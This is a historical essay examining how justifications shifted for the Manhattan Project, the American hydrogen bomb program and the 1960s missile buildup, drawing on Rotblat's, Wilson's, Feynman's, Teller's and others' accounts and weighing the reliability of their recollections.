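Wellerstein notes that the French dispute surfaced in December 1944. By Rotblat's account, he had asked to leave some weeks earlier. If so, the dispute can't have prompted his request, though it may have helped him leave quickly. He also said that Chadwick was unhappy because the request would cause trouble with the Americans. Both points rest on Rotblat's word. But Chadwick had work for him in Britain, reviving the physics department at Liverpool and collating the data that British scientists brought home from the Manhattan Project. Rotblat stayed in the field at first, teaching nuclear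 physics for several years to people he knew would work on the British atomic program.

Rotblat's dates are not consistent either. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 that Chadwick had brought the news about Germany in October 1944. Sherwin pointed out that this was before the Alsos mission had found its evidence, but Rotblat was sure of the month. The University of Warsaw's *Józef Rotblat* (2024) quotes him as saying November. It also questions his story that a box with all his documents disappeared on a train to New York, because the Churchill Archives Centre holds many of his papers from Los Alamos.

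Stan Norris, who wrote a biography of Groves, used the general's appointment book to date the dinner, most likely to the end of March 1944. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, he noted that Rotblat then stayed for another eight months. The delay is consistent with what Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books shortly before he died, that the remark had shocked him but was not what finally made him leave. He left because of the news about Germany, which is also the reason he gives in the 1985 essay.

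Rotblat told Sherwin that for many years he had not wanted to talk about the episode. He wrote the essay only because John Holdren, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made it a condition of doing something else for him. His reluctance makes it less likely that he invented the story to help the campaign against nuclear weapons that he had led for decades. He also warned readers that he had left out personal matters, and that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". These presumably included his wife's fate. He told Sherwin that the official reason for his departure was partly true, since he had heard nothing from her for years. In 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered her.

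Rotblat's essay is good evidence that a scientist at Los Alamos could see in 1944 that the original reason for the bomb had gone, but weaker evidence that this was enough to make someone leave. Rotblat also had a missing wife and a job waiting for him in Liverpool, and his Polish passport was a nuisance to his superiors. Edward Condon and Felix Bloch had left Los Alamos before him, in 1943, when the German threat still seemed real. Condon's complaint was about the security rules.

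### Groves and the Russians

In 1985 Rotblat recalled Groves saying that the "real purpose" of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, but added that he might not have the exact words. Four years later he told Sherwin that Groves had called this one of the purposes. The first version implies that Germany was a pretext, at least for Groves, while the second implies only that he had an added reason, which would be less surprising in a general thinking about the postwar world. A single dinner remark, remembered after forty years, is too little evidence to decide between them. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect".

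Groves said something similar in 1954, at the hearing that ended Oppenheimer's security clearance. He testified that he had lost any illusions about the Soviet Union within about two weeks of taking charge of the project in September 1942. The Men Who Said No, a website about conscientious objectors, quotes his statement that "Russia was our enemy and the project was conducted on that basis". The testimony makes Rotblat's story more believable, although Rotblat could have read it before he wrote his essay. But the hearing was about security, and Groves may have meant only that he kept the project's secrets from the Soviet Union, not that he was building the bomb to threaten it.

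In 1954 Groves also had good reason to stress how early he had distrusted the Russians, since he had approved Oppenheimer's clearance during the war. He had tried to protect himself before. In November 1946, as he prepared to hand the project to the Atomic Energy Commission, he wrote to its chairman that he had cleared some people despite considerable doubt about their loyalty, and recommended that the commission consider removing them. Wellerstein reads the letter as an attempt to pass on the blame if any of them caused trouble.

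A note that Groves made on 27 March 1945, quoted in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002), is better evidence than either recollection. The under secretary of war had asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves replied that he had heard no such rumours, and that flinching would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but would not remove the need to go ahead.

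Germany surrendered six weeks later. So Groves, who was in charge, knew that the reason for the race would soon be gone and had already decided that this would make no difference. In the passage that Byers quotes, he did not say why the work was still necessary or mention the Soviet Union. The only harm from holding back that he described was damage to reputations, which supports Makhijani's view that officials were afraid of having nothing to show for the project.

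### The physicists who stayed

When Makhijani told Hans Bethe in 1995 about the 1943 minutes that named Japan as the target, Bethe was "amazed" by both the decision and the reasons for it. Glenn Seaborg, who had led the team that first isolated plutonium, told Makhijani that in 1944 he and his colleagues had certainly expected Germany to be the target, though they had perhaps moved away from this idea as Germany's defeat became more predictable. IEER asks how many scientists would have left if they had known about the minutes.

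Bethe's and Seaborg's accounts show how little senior scientists knew about the planning, but they don't settle why both men kept working after Germany surrendered. Seaborg later told the Academy of Achievement that after the surrender the question arose of whether to use the bomb on Japan, but he did not mention anyone asking whether to finish it.

Richard Feynman, then a young group leader, gave no new reason for staying. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave in 1975, he described how his computing team dropped every other problem before the test and worked extra shifts to finish one set of results. He recalled that everyone held parties after the test except the physicist Robert Wilson, who sat moping and said that they had made a terrible thing. Feynman explained that he and the others had started for a good reason, then became absorbed in hard, exciting work, and "you stop thinking,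 you know; you just stop". According to Byers, Feynman told the BBC shortly before his death that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

This unflattering admission suggests that some of the people who worked on the bomb did not need a new reason to continue once the German threat was gone. A physicist with a problem to solve that week can keep working without the justification an official must give when asking for another year's money.

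Wilson, who led the cyclotron group at Los Alamos in which Rotblat had worked, remembered more discussion than Feynman did. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he described a meeting he called "Impact of the Gadget", using the laboratory's word for the bomb. He thought it took place between January and April 1945. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers, but Wilson held the meeting anyway. About twenty people came to the cyclotron building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

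Oppenheimer came too, and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that the founding conference of the United Nations would soon meet in San Francisco, and that if its delegates did not know atomic bombs were possible, they would plan a peace that failed to account for them. Many of the scientists also suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it. They agreed that they should build and demonstrate it, if only for the sake of a lasting peace.

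At this meeting, people who had started work on the bomb because of Germany openly asked whether to continue, and found a reason that did not depend on Germany. That reason resembles Bush and Conant's hope that a shocking first use would lead to international control. But the twenty people there had no power to stop the project, and the man who gave them the reason was responsible for finishing it. Wilson called the argument a "rationalization".

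The argument also had a deadline, which the project missed. The conference opened on 25 April, and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, almost three weeks before the first test. If the scientists had been working mainly to inform the delegates, they should have reconsidered then, but Wilson described no second meeting. The argument was also a better case for a demonstration, which Wilson still wanted, than for an attack on a city.

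### How far to trust the recollections

The United Nations argument was enough to convince Wilson and his colleagues to go back to work, though it might not have persuaded Congress to pay for a bomb. No official document would show that this was why they went back.

The scientists' memories are less reliable about timing. In his National Security Archive interview, Rotblat said that many colleagues changed their minds about the bomb when Japan entered the war and its cruelty to prisoners became known. Japan entered the war in December 1941, more than a year before the laboratory at Los Alamos opened. The mistake is understandable in an old man speaking off the cuff, but it matters here because the question is whether Japan became a reason to build the bomb before or after Germany stopped being one.

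Everyone who gave these accounts also knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Saying they had stayed out of curiosity may have been ordinary in 1944, but after the bombings it was a confession. Saving American lives became the standard public defence of the bombings, so people had a reason to remember it as their motive. They need not have been lying, since experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choices. The surviving accounts also come mainly from famous or troubled scientists. The majority, whom Rotblat described as content, had less to explain, and fewer interviewers asked them about their reasons.

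### The protests of June and July 1945

Some scientists put their objections in writing before the bombs fell. Most of them worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had largely solved its main technical problems. They had time to talk, which Byers contrasts with the rush to finish the work at Los Alamos. This fits Feynman's explanation, although the Chicago scientists also had less unfinished work to lose.

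Leo Szilard, the physicist who had helped prompt Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, wrote a memorandum for the president in March 1945 warning that an enemy could smuggle atomic bombs into American cities and set them off later. Roosevelt died before they could meet, so Szilard took the memorandum to James Byrnes. He recalled that Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

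On 2 June the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, told his staff about the Interim Committee. According to the Department of Energy's OSTI, the scientists thought that having built the bomb gave them a right to help decide how the government used it. A committee under the chemistry director, James Franck, with Szilard and Seaborg among its seven members, finished a report on 11 June. The committee argued that the United States would lose the world's trust and set off an arms race if it made a surprise attack on Japan. They preferred to demonstrate the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island.

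A demonstration requires a working bomb, so the Franck Report was an argument for completing it. According to Byers, there had been talk in Chicago of forgoing even a test, but the committee did not recommend that. In case international control proved impossible, it advised delaying the arms race for as long as possible "in order to increase our headstart still further", in a passage that Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) reproduces. Groves had told Stimson in April that the United States must keep its lead. The two sides disagreed about whether to bomb a city, but both had a reason other than Germany to continue the work.

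Compton sent the report to Stimson with a covering note that, in Byers's view, was meant to weaken its effect. Four days later a panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman, which about seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed in July. The signatories wrote that the United States had had to fear an atomic attack, but Germany's defeat had removed that danger. They concluded that the United States should not use the bomb on Japan unless it had first published its peace terms in detail and Japan had refused them, but they did not ask Truman to stop making bombs.

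At Los Alamos, Edward Teller decided not to circulate the petition after talking to Oppenheimer. He later regretted being so easily persuaded. One reason he gave was that he had wanted to stay on friendly terms with Oppenheimer, which is close to the concern for careers on Rotblat's list.

The 1963 newspaper article *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* reports that only a few statements of opposition seem to have reached Truman. One came from O. C. Brewster, who helped produce the material for the bomb. Unlike Franck and Szilard, he objected to the weapon itself, and told the president that it "must not be permitted to exist on earth".

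## The hydrogen bomb's successive justifications, 1942 to the late 1950s

By July 1945, when the Chicago scientists signed their petition, a few physicists had been thinking about a much bigger bomb, the Super, for three years. Work on it continued after the defeat of Germany and Japan, and its supporters kept finding different reasons for it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) divides the story into five stages.

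| Stage | Main reason for working on the Super | Work under way |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 to August 1945 | A natural next step after the fission bomb | Theory, by a small group under Edward Teller |
| August 1945 to the end of 1946 | To learn how bad it could be | Theory, while most leading scientists opposed building it |
| 1947 to August 1949 | Rearmament after talks on international control failed | Almost none |
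| September 1949 to mid-1950 | The Soviet atomic bomb | A secret debate, then Truman's order to go ahead |
| From mid-1950 | A race with the Soviet Union | A workable design in 1951 and a first test in 1952 |

### A wartime goal

Teller and Enrico Fermi talked about a hydrogen bomb over lunch early in 1942. That summer Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists at Berkeley. Hans Bethe recalled that they expected the fission bomb to be so simple that they could put their main effort into fusion. Fusion fuel would cost cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for fissionable material, and adding more fusion fuel would make the explosion bigger with no obvious limit. Teller's first rough equations suggested that the bomb might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust, but better calculations at Berkeley removed that worry.

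Both the fission bomb and the Super turned out to be hard to build. Teller wanted the Super to fuse deuterium nuclei, a heavy form of hydrogen, which requires a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. By February 1944 the Los Alamos theorists feared that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to reach that temperature. Adding tritium, a still heavier form, would lower the temperature required, but tritium was extremely difficult to make. Oppenheimer gave the Super a low priority, though he let Teller spend most of the last year of the war working on it.

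In the autumn of 1944 Oppenheimer and Fermi each advised Washington to pursue the Super in peacetime. A committee on postwar policy agreed on 28 December, about a month after the Alsos mission had read the Strasbourg papers. Its members warned that such weapons might let "an enemy", which they did not name, decide a war in a single day. Vannevar Bush and James Conant had the Soviet Union in mind, but they hoped the prospect of a Super would persuade Roosevelt to seek international control. By May 1945 Conant gave equal priority to an all-out research program and an international armament commission. In June the Interim Committee's four scientific advisers put the Super first among the developments they recommended.

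Galison and Bernstein found no scientist at Los Alamos who expressed moral, technical or strategic doubts about the Super during the war.

### After Hiroshima

The four advisers were Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. They reversed themselves in little more than three months. In late September 1945 Compton wrote that they "should prefer defeat in war to a victory" won through the human disaster the Super would cause. They still thought someone could probably build it, and the Soviet Union had done nothing in the meantime to make it less useful. But they had seen what fission bombs did to two cities. Compton suggested revisiting the question in ten years, when an international government might exist to take charge of it.

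Teller disagreed. "If the development is possible, it is out of our powers to prevent it," he wrote to Fermi on 31 October. He thought the United States could only delay the Super by some years. International control was his opponents' main hope, but Teller used it as a reason to continue, arguing that control would have "a more stable basis" if people knew the full extent of the danger. Oppenheimer had made a similar argument at Robert Wilson's meeting earlier that year, when he told the scientists to finish the fission bomb for the sake of the United Nations.

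Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, justified the work in a talk on 1 October by comparing it to cancer research. People have to study cancer even though nobody wants it, he argued, and likewise "we must know how terrible it is". Bradbury said that this did not mean building a Super, which he did not expect to happen "in our time". But he also called "feasible" a weasel word, because only building a thing shows whether it can be built. By that reasoning, fully understanding the danger would require building the bomb.

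Both arguments would have applied even if the Soviet Union had had no nuclear program, although Teller assumed that somebody would eventually build a Super. Bradbury also had to keep his laboratory going. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a dissertation chapter on postwar Los Alamos, describes how the laboratory's sense of mission almost vanished in 1945 and its scientists left. The theoretical division shrank from 35 senior staff to eight within a year. Bradbury told those who remained that work on unanswered questions would give them some intellectual stimulus, and that another test "might even be FUN".

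In April 1946 Teller and others held a conference at Los Alamos to review the design. They concluded that a Super could probably be built and would work, and discussed possible peacetime uses for it. The physicist Philip Morrison had feared that enthusiasts would start a large program without a political decision, but the conference report acknowledged that the next step was a matter of "the highest national policy". Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union, attended the conference.

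### Rearmament without urgency

Negotiations over the Baruch plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed in December 1946. Within two months Fermi was urging the new Atomic Energy Commission to take up the Super, and it agreed. Oppenheimer, who chaired the nine scientific advisers on the commission's General Advisory Committee, objected weakly and then went along. Compton recalled changing his mind in 1947 or 1948 and deciding that the Super "should first be in our hands".

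The failure of negotiations undermined only part of the case these men had made in 1945. They no longer hoped for an agreement, but Compton's preference for defeat over that kind of victory had never depended on Soviet cooperation. Galison and Bernstein attribute his change of mind to growing fear of the Soviet Union. The argument for pursuing knowledge also continued. In June 1948, when Conant was uneasy about the booster, a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel to increase the blast, Fermi replied that it was unwise "to remain in ignorance of the possibilities".

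Very little work followed. Teller later counted three senior physicists who had worked on the Super from 1947 to 1949, for a combined eleven months. On 23 August 1949 he put the Super last on his list of subjects for a meeting at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb six days later.

The armed forces had not asked for a Super either. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms* describes them as having little interest in or knowledge of it before 1949. In 1948 Marshall Holloway, a physicist at Los Alamos, estimated that the warhead would weigh 30,000 pounds and measure 30 feet by 16, which he called "a honey of a design problem". According to Correll (2015), President Truman first heard of the hydrogen bomb in October 1949.

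### The Soviet bomb and the call to "stay ahead"

An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test, and Truman announced the news on 23 September 1949. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, proposed an effort on the Super comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. "That is the way to stay ahead," he wrote. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), sent the following month, Strauss openly acknowledged that the proposal was older than the Soviet bomb. He explained that scientists at Los Alamos had suggested the weapon during the war and that his own memorandum had reopened the question.

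Lawrence, now a supporter again, went to Washington with the physicist Luis Alvarez to campaign for the Super. They told Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead. They pointed out that Pyotr Kapitza, a leading Soviet physicist, was an expert on light elements, and argued that a country unable to match the American stock of fission bombs would have good reason to try for something bigger. These were reasons to suspect a Soviet program, but they did not show that one existed. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, admitted that the Americans knew almost nothing about Soviet progress, and concluded that they should therefore work as fast as their resources allowed. Groves had made similar use of gaps in the intelligence on Germany.

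Teller now wrote that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless". This differed greatly from his letter to Fermi, but he may not have changed his mind. He already distrusted the Soviet Union deeply in the winter of 1945–46, so the race may already have been an unstated reason, which he could argue more effectively after the Soviet test. A paper for Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, reported that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project", while others just as distinguished opposed it.

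### Two ways of saying no

The commission asked its General Advisory Committee what to do, and eight of the nine members met in the last days of October. A week earlier Oppenheimer had written to Conant that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", but by the end of the meeting he had signed a call to renounce it. He later credited much of this change to Conant, who had told him that the Super would be built "over my dead body".

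All eight opposed the proposed effort, although they thought the chance of success within five years was better than even. Some of their objections were practical. Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology, set out the arithmetic in December. The area that a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy:

1,000^(2/3) = 100

A Super with a thousand times the energy of a fission bomb would therefore destroy only a hundred times the area. DuBridge thought that thirty fission bombs could do the same job on any realistic target, and that making one Super would take enough material and reactor time to make eight of them. By that measure, the Super was nearly four times as efficient. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that it was two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed, a much smaller advantage than its explosive power suggested.

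The moral objection was stronger, but the members disagreed about what followed from it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that a Super "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should renounce it whatever the Soviets did. They argued that if the Soviets attacked with one, the Americans could retaliate with fission bombs. In a separate statement, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted Truman to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge would need no inspectors, because a country could not get far without a test, and other countries could probably detect one from outside.

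Galison and Bernstein point out that neither statement explained why the members, who had supported slow work on the Super since 1947, now wanted none. Robert LeBaron, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the commission, asked why there was so much fuss about speeding up a program that already existed. One answer is that a few months of calculation a year hardly amounted to a program, so the committee had never before had to decide whether to build the weapon.

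The commissioners voted three to two against the Super. Strauss, who supported it, put three questions in writing to Henry Smyth, a physicist who had opposed it. Smyth answered "yes" to the first two, whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try. The third was whether the United States could then afford to be without one. Smyth wrote "I don't know", and asked whether the country could afford the international situation that it had helped to create.

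### The seven-minute meeting

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) answered Strauss's last question on 23 November. They wrote that it "would be intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not, and that the United States had to find out whether a thermonuclear explosion was feasible. In January 1950 they added that the Super could serve as a deterrent, a means of retaliation and an offensive weapon, and would reassure allies. Developing one to the point of a test would cost $100 million to $200 million. They replied to the charge of genocide that they did not intend to destroy cities as an end in itself, and that it was "folly to argue whether one weapon is more immoral than another" in war.

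In the terms of the simple rule, the Chiefs put c at a tenth or less of the Manhattan Project's cost and gave almost no separate weight to h. The advisory committee's case rested mainly on h. McMahon attacked that case by asking what moral difference there was between one Super and the 143 fission bombs that would destroy the same area. DuBridge answered that if America's moral position was already bad, the country should try to improve it.

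Truman appointed three men to advise him: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission and opposed the Super. Acheson had the deciding vote. After talking to Oppenheimer, he asked an associate, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" By 19 January Truman had already said that the Joint Chiefs' paper made sense.

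The three men met Truman on 31 January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, described the meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman cut short Lilienthal's speech of regret and asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded. "In that case," Truman said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." These quotations come from Acheson's assistant, who was probably repeating what Acheson had told him. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

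Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a Super, without asking whether they were trying to. They were, and Correll dates their work on a hydrogen bomb to 1948, with help from information stolen at Los Alamos. Roosevelt had started the atomic bomb because of a German project that barely existed. Truman guessed correctly about the Soviet project, though his advisers had little evidence of it.

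Truman announced that he had told the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons". Lilienthal had suggested the word "continue", perhaps to protect the commission from the charge that it had neglected the Super. The word made a large new commitment sound routine. In March, after Fuchs had confessed to spying, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production before anyone knew whether the bomb would work.

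### From Korea to a workable design

In October 1949 Bethe considered joining the project. Then he talked to the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like, and they agreed that even a victory would not leave a world worth preserving. Early in 1950 he campaigned publicly against the weapon. He argued that Americans disliked the Soviet system because of its methods, and could not defend their own values by obliterating Russian cities. He accepted only one reason for developing the Super: the Soviets might get it first and use it to force a surrender.

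That exception soon became important. When war broke out in Korea in June 1950, Bethe agreed to consult on the project, still hoping to find that the bomb was impossible. For a while it seemed to be, because the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that Teller's design would need far more tritium than he had thought, and that the deuterium would probably stop burning even if it could be lit. The weapon that had divided Washington a few months earlier would almost certainly have failed. The commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary ones.

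Work went on regardless, and early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a new design. In the old one, the fission bomb was meant to ignite the fusion fuel by heating it. In the new one, X-rays from the fission bomb compress the fuel first, so it burns much more readily. Oppenheimer later called the idea "technically sweet", and said that when scientists see something like that, they go ahead with it and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

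The advisory committee backed the new design, and no one raised the moral objections of 1949 when its members met the weapon designers at Princeton in June 1951. Bethe thought that if the bomb would work, the United States was in a race it had to win. He had completely reversed his conclusion, but he was applying the condition he had stated in 1950. Fermi had also thought that the United States must have the Super if the Soviets developed it. The committee's support is harder to reconcile with the earlier position of its majority, who had wanted to renounce the weapon even if the Soviets built one.

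### The attempt to postpone the first test

In the spring of 1952 Acheson set up a panel on arms control that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, with Bundy as its secretary. The panel tried to stop the first full test, planned for that autumn, and to have all such tests banned. Its members argued that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing, and that the United States would be safer if neither did. Bush took the case to Acheson, who refused to change the plan. Bundy writes that nobody asked Truman to delay the test to seek a ban.

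There was also talk of a short delay until after the November election. Bundy says Truman rejected the idea because it would let politics affect national security. Galison and Bernstein, who had access to Dean's diary, say Truman tried to get the delay and gave up when his advisers told him it would be too wasteful. If they are right, even the president who had ordered the work found the schedule difficult to change by then.

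The device tested on 1 November 1952 weighed 82 tons and exploded with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT, destroying the islet it stood on. Two weeks later the Americans tested a pure fission bomb about forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some of its designers had thought it might replace the Super, but its success did not reduce enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. Strauss insisted that the tests did not prove the United States had any lead over the Soviet Union.

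### Reasons that came after the bomb

In November 1949 LeBaron had told Manley that the existence of a weapon "always brought forth new ideas as to how it could be used". He was talking about attacks on massed troops, which the military had only just begun to consider, but his remark also fits the rest of the 1950s, when the hydrogen bomb's existence kept prompting new ideas for its use.

The first new advantage was the hydrogen bomb's great power for its weight, which became a reason to want the weapon as designers made it smaller. Size had originally been one of the main objections to the Super, and the blast would have destroyed any bomber that dropped it. Teller apparently suggested using long-range missiles instead, in lectures that the physicist Harris Mayer summarised in 1950. One warhead later carried by the Minuteman missile was less than six feet long and weighed about 700 pounds,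 according to Correll. Such a small, powerful warhead would have been a strong reason to start the program if anyone had known in 1942 or 1949 that it was possible.

Fallout led to a second argument. In March 1954 the American Bravo test in the Pacific exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what its designers had predicted. Its fallout contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state seriously considered a halt to testing, partly because the protests were damaging America's reputation, but Strauss and the Joint Chiefs talked them out of it. In 1957 Teller and Lawrence told Eisenhower that further tests would allow them to make "clean" bombs with very little fallout. On this argument, a test ban would leave the world with the dirty ones. Cleaner bombs were worth having if hydrogen bombs were going to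 exist anyway, but that could not have justified inventing them.

The third argument was that nuclear explosions had peaceful uses. Also in 1957, the commission began Project Plowshare, which studied using them to dig harbours and canals. The 1946 conference had already discussed peacetime uses. The Soviet threat remained the main reason for the hydrogen bomb, but Plowshare gave the weapons laboratories a peaceful purpose to offer if governments stopped testing bombs.

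### Could the United States have waited?

Strauss believed that Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb came just in time. In August 1953, less than a year after the first American test, the Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion, and Strauss doubted that the United States could have caught up if it had started later.

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the two countries' tests. The Soviet bomb of 1953 yielded about 400,000 tons of TNT, far less than the American device of 1952. The Soviets did not test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, twenty months after Bravo. York argued that even if the Americans had done nothing until August 1953, they could have had an equivalent weapon at about the same time as the Soviets, and that their much larger stock of fission bombs would have protected them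 in the meantime. He also thought the Soviets would probably have taken longer without the American test of 1952, which showed them that a better design existed.

York's timetable depends on the Americans finding the Teller-Ulam design without much delay even if they had started later. In 1952 Bethe wrote that the design had come from a series of accidents and that nobody could have predicted when it would appear. He was defending Los Alamos against the charge that it had worked too slowly, but if he was right, a program that began in 1953 might have been stuck for years. Teller maintained that the design followed naturally from earlier work and that more effort would have produced it sooner. Teller's account therefore supports York's case for waiting better than Bethe's does. The Soviets' success in 1955 also suggests that other good physicists could find the idea, although the Soviets may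 have learned something from American fallout.

Bundy found York persuasive on the technical question but not on the political one. He argued that any president who renounced the weapon would have suffered very heavy political damage if the Soviets had then appeared to make a breakthrough. He thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but complained that nobody had offered him a third, proposing a ban on thermonuclear tests. Fermi and Rabi had come close to suggesting this. A ban would have allowed theoretical work to continue, and the Americans could have monitored compliance with the methods that had detected the Soviet test in 1949.

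Opinion polls from 1950 partly support Bundy. Around the time of Truman's announcement, 73 percent of Americans approved of building the bomb, but the public was almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, 68 percent wanted to seek international control before going ahead, although most expected the attempt to fail. Truman could probably have made the offer without ruining himself politically, especially if research had continued in the meantime.

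Stalin might not have accepted a ban, and Bundy did not claim that he would have. A ban would also have needed a rule for boosted fission bombs, which involve some fusion and which the advisory committee wanted to keep developing. But by York's argument, the proposal was less risky than it looked. If the Soviets had broken the agreement with a test, the United States would have known about it and would probably have had time to respond.

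### Was the Super a project in search of reasons?

The idea of a hydrogen bomb was seven years older than the Soviet atomic bomb and eight years older than the Korean War. Teller supported it throughout, first as a wartime possibility, then as an aid to international control, then as the only way to avoid defeat. In 1950 he added that scientists had a duty to find out what nature allowed and should leave decisions about its use to elected representatives. Because he reached the same conclusion from such different premises, it is reasonable to suspect that the premises had little influence on it.

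But most of the others did not behave like Teller. Fermi supported the Super in 1944, opposed it in 1945, supported it in 1947, opposed it in 1949 and worked on it after Truman's decision. Lawrence and Compton turned against it after Hiroshima and later came back. People who only want excuses to continue do not usually withdraw their support so often. Many of these changes followed real events, including the bombing of two cities, the failure of negotiations and the Soviet test. The amount of work also followed events, and the program nearly stopped between 1947 and 1949, when there was no urgent threat.

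The opponents also changed their arguments. Strauss complained in 1951 that men who had objected to the Super on moral grounds were now objecting on scientific ones. *Super Bomb* (Young and Schilling, 2019) describes how, after Truman's decision, resistance shifted to other questions, such as tactical nuclear weapons and air defence. In the authors' view, much of the dispute was really about whether the United States should rely on bombing cities. This helps explain the opposition of Conant, who disliked the Super partly because he wanted conscription and stronger conventional forces in Europe. It explains less about Fermi and Rabi, who were willing to accept the weapon if the Soviets would not give it up.

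The Manhattan Project began as a response to a possible German atomic bomb, a threat that later disappeared. Nobody seems to have justified the Super by pointing to a German hydrogen bomb, so Germany's defeat removed no reason specific to it. Soviet hostility, the Soviet atomic bomb, the Korean War and finally a Soviet hydrogen bomb later became reasons for a project that had never depended on any of them. The fighting in Korea stopped in 1953, but the other threats lasted through the 1950s, so the Super is mainly a case of added reasons rather than rationale substitution.

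The hydrogen bomb also fares better than the atomic bomb on the fourth of the five questions. Fear of a Soviet Super would have been enough to start the program in 1949, and in practice it did, since almost nothing existed when Strauss asked for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The earlier work still mattered, because it gave Teller, Lawrence and Strauss a specific weapon to propose when the Soviet test alarmed Washington. No comparable group of enthusiasts backed Conant's alternative of a larger army.

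## Other weapons programs: some found new reasons and some stopped

The atomic bomb program continued after the German threat ended, and new threats became reasons to continue the hydrogen bomb program. Many of the same people worked on both, so we can't tell from these two programs whether this is usual. Later programs had different leaders and costs, and several stopped.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. John Kennedy made this "missile gap" a major issue in the 1960 election. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, written by an intelligence official two decades later, describes press reports of hundreds of Soviet launchers.

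Official forecasts of the Soviet ICBM force varied widely. According to a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agency had predicted in 1960 that the Soviets would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 and 400 by mid-1963. For the same dates, the Air Force predicted 200 and 700, while the Army and Navy predicted 50 and 200. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, had the most to gain from a high estimate.

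American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies' *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* made a "sharp downward revision" in the estimated Soviet force, to 10 to 25 launchers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which uses the episode as a warning about AI, follows Daniel Ellsberg's memoir in counting four Soviet ICBMs and about forty American ones, so the United States was ahead on either figure.

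Kennedy's government had started to expand its missile force before this estimate. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House quickly disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. The September estimate did not reverse the expansion. Eisenhower's last plans had called for about 540 Minutemen and 19 missile submarines, and the United States ended up with 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines.

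McNamara gave the new reason in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that in 1961 the Soviets had few missiles but could have built many more, so the United States had to insure against that. He conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The argument is reasonable because missiles take years to build, and satellites could show how many launchers the Soviets had but not how many they intended to build. But the margin of safety was large. American intelligence put the Soviet force at 105 to 120 operational launchers in October 1963, well short of even the Army and Navy's forecast for that summer.

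The argument also does not explain why the number was 1,000. The journalist David Halberstam later told a story in which Kennedy's advisers said that a much smaller force would do, and McNamara agreed. Kennedy asked why McNamara was requesting 950 missiles, then. McNamara replied that it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being murdered. If the story is accurate, fear of future Soviet missiles was a sincere reason for having a large force, but domestic politics helped set its size.

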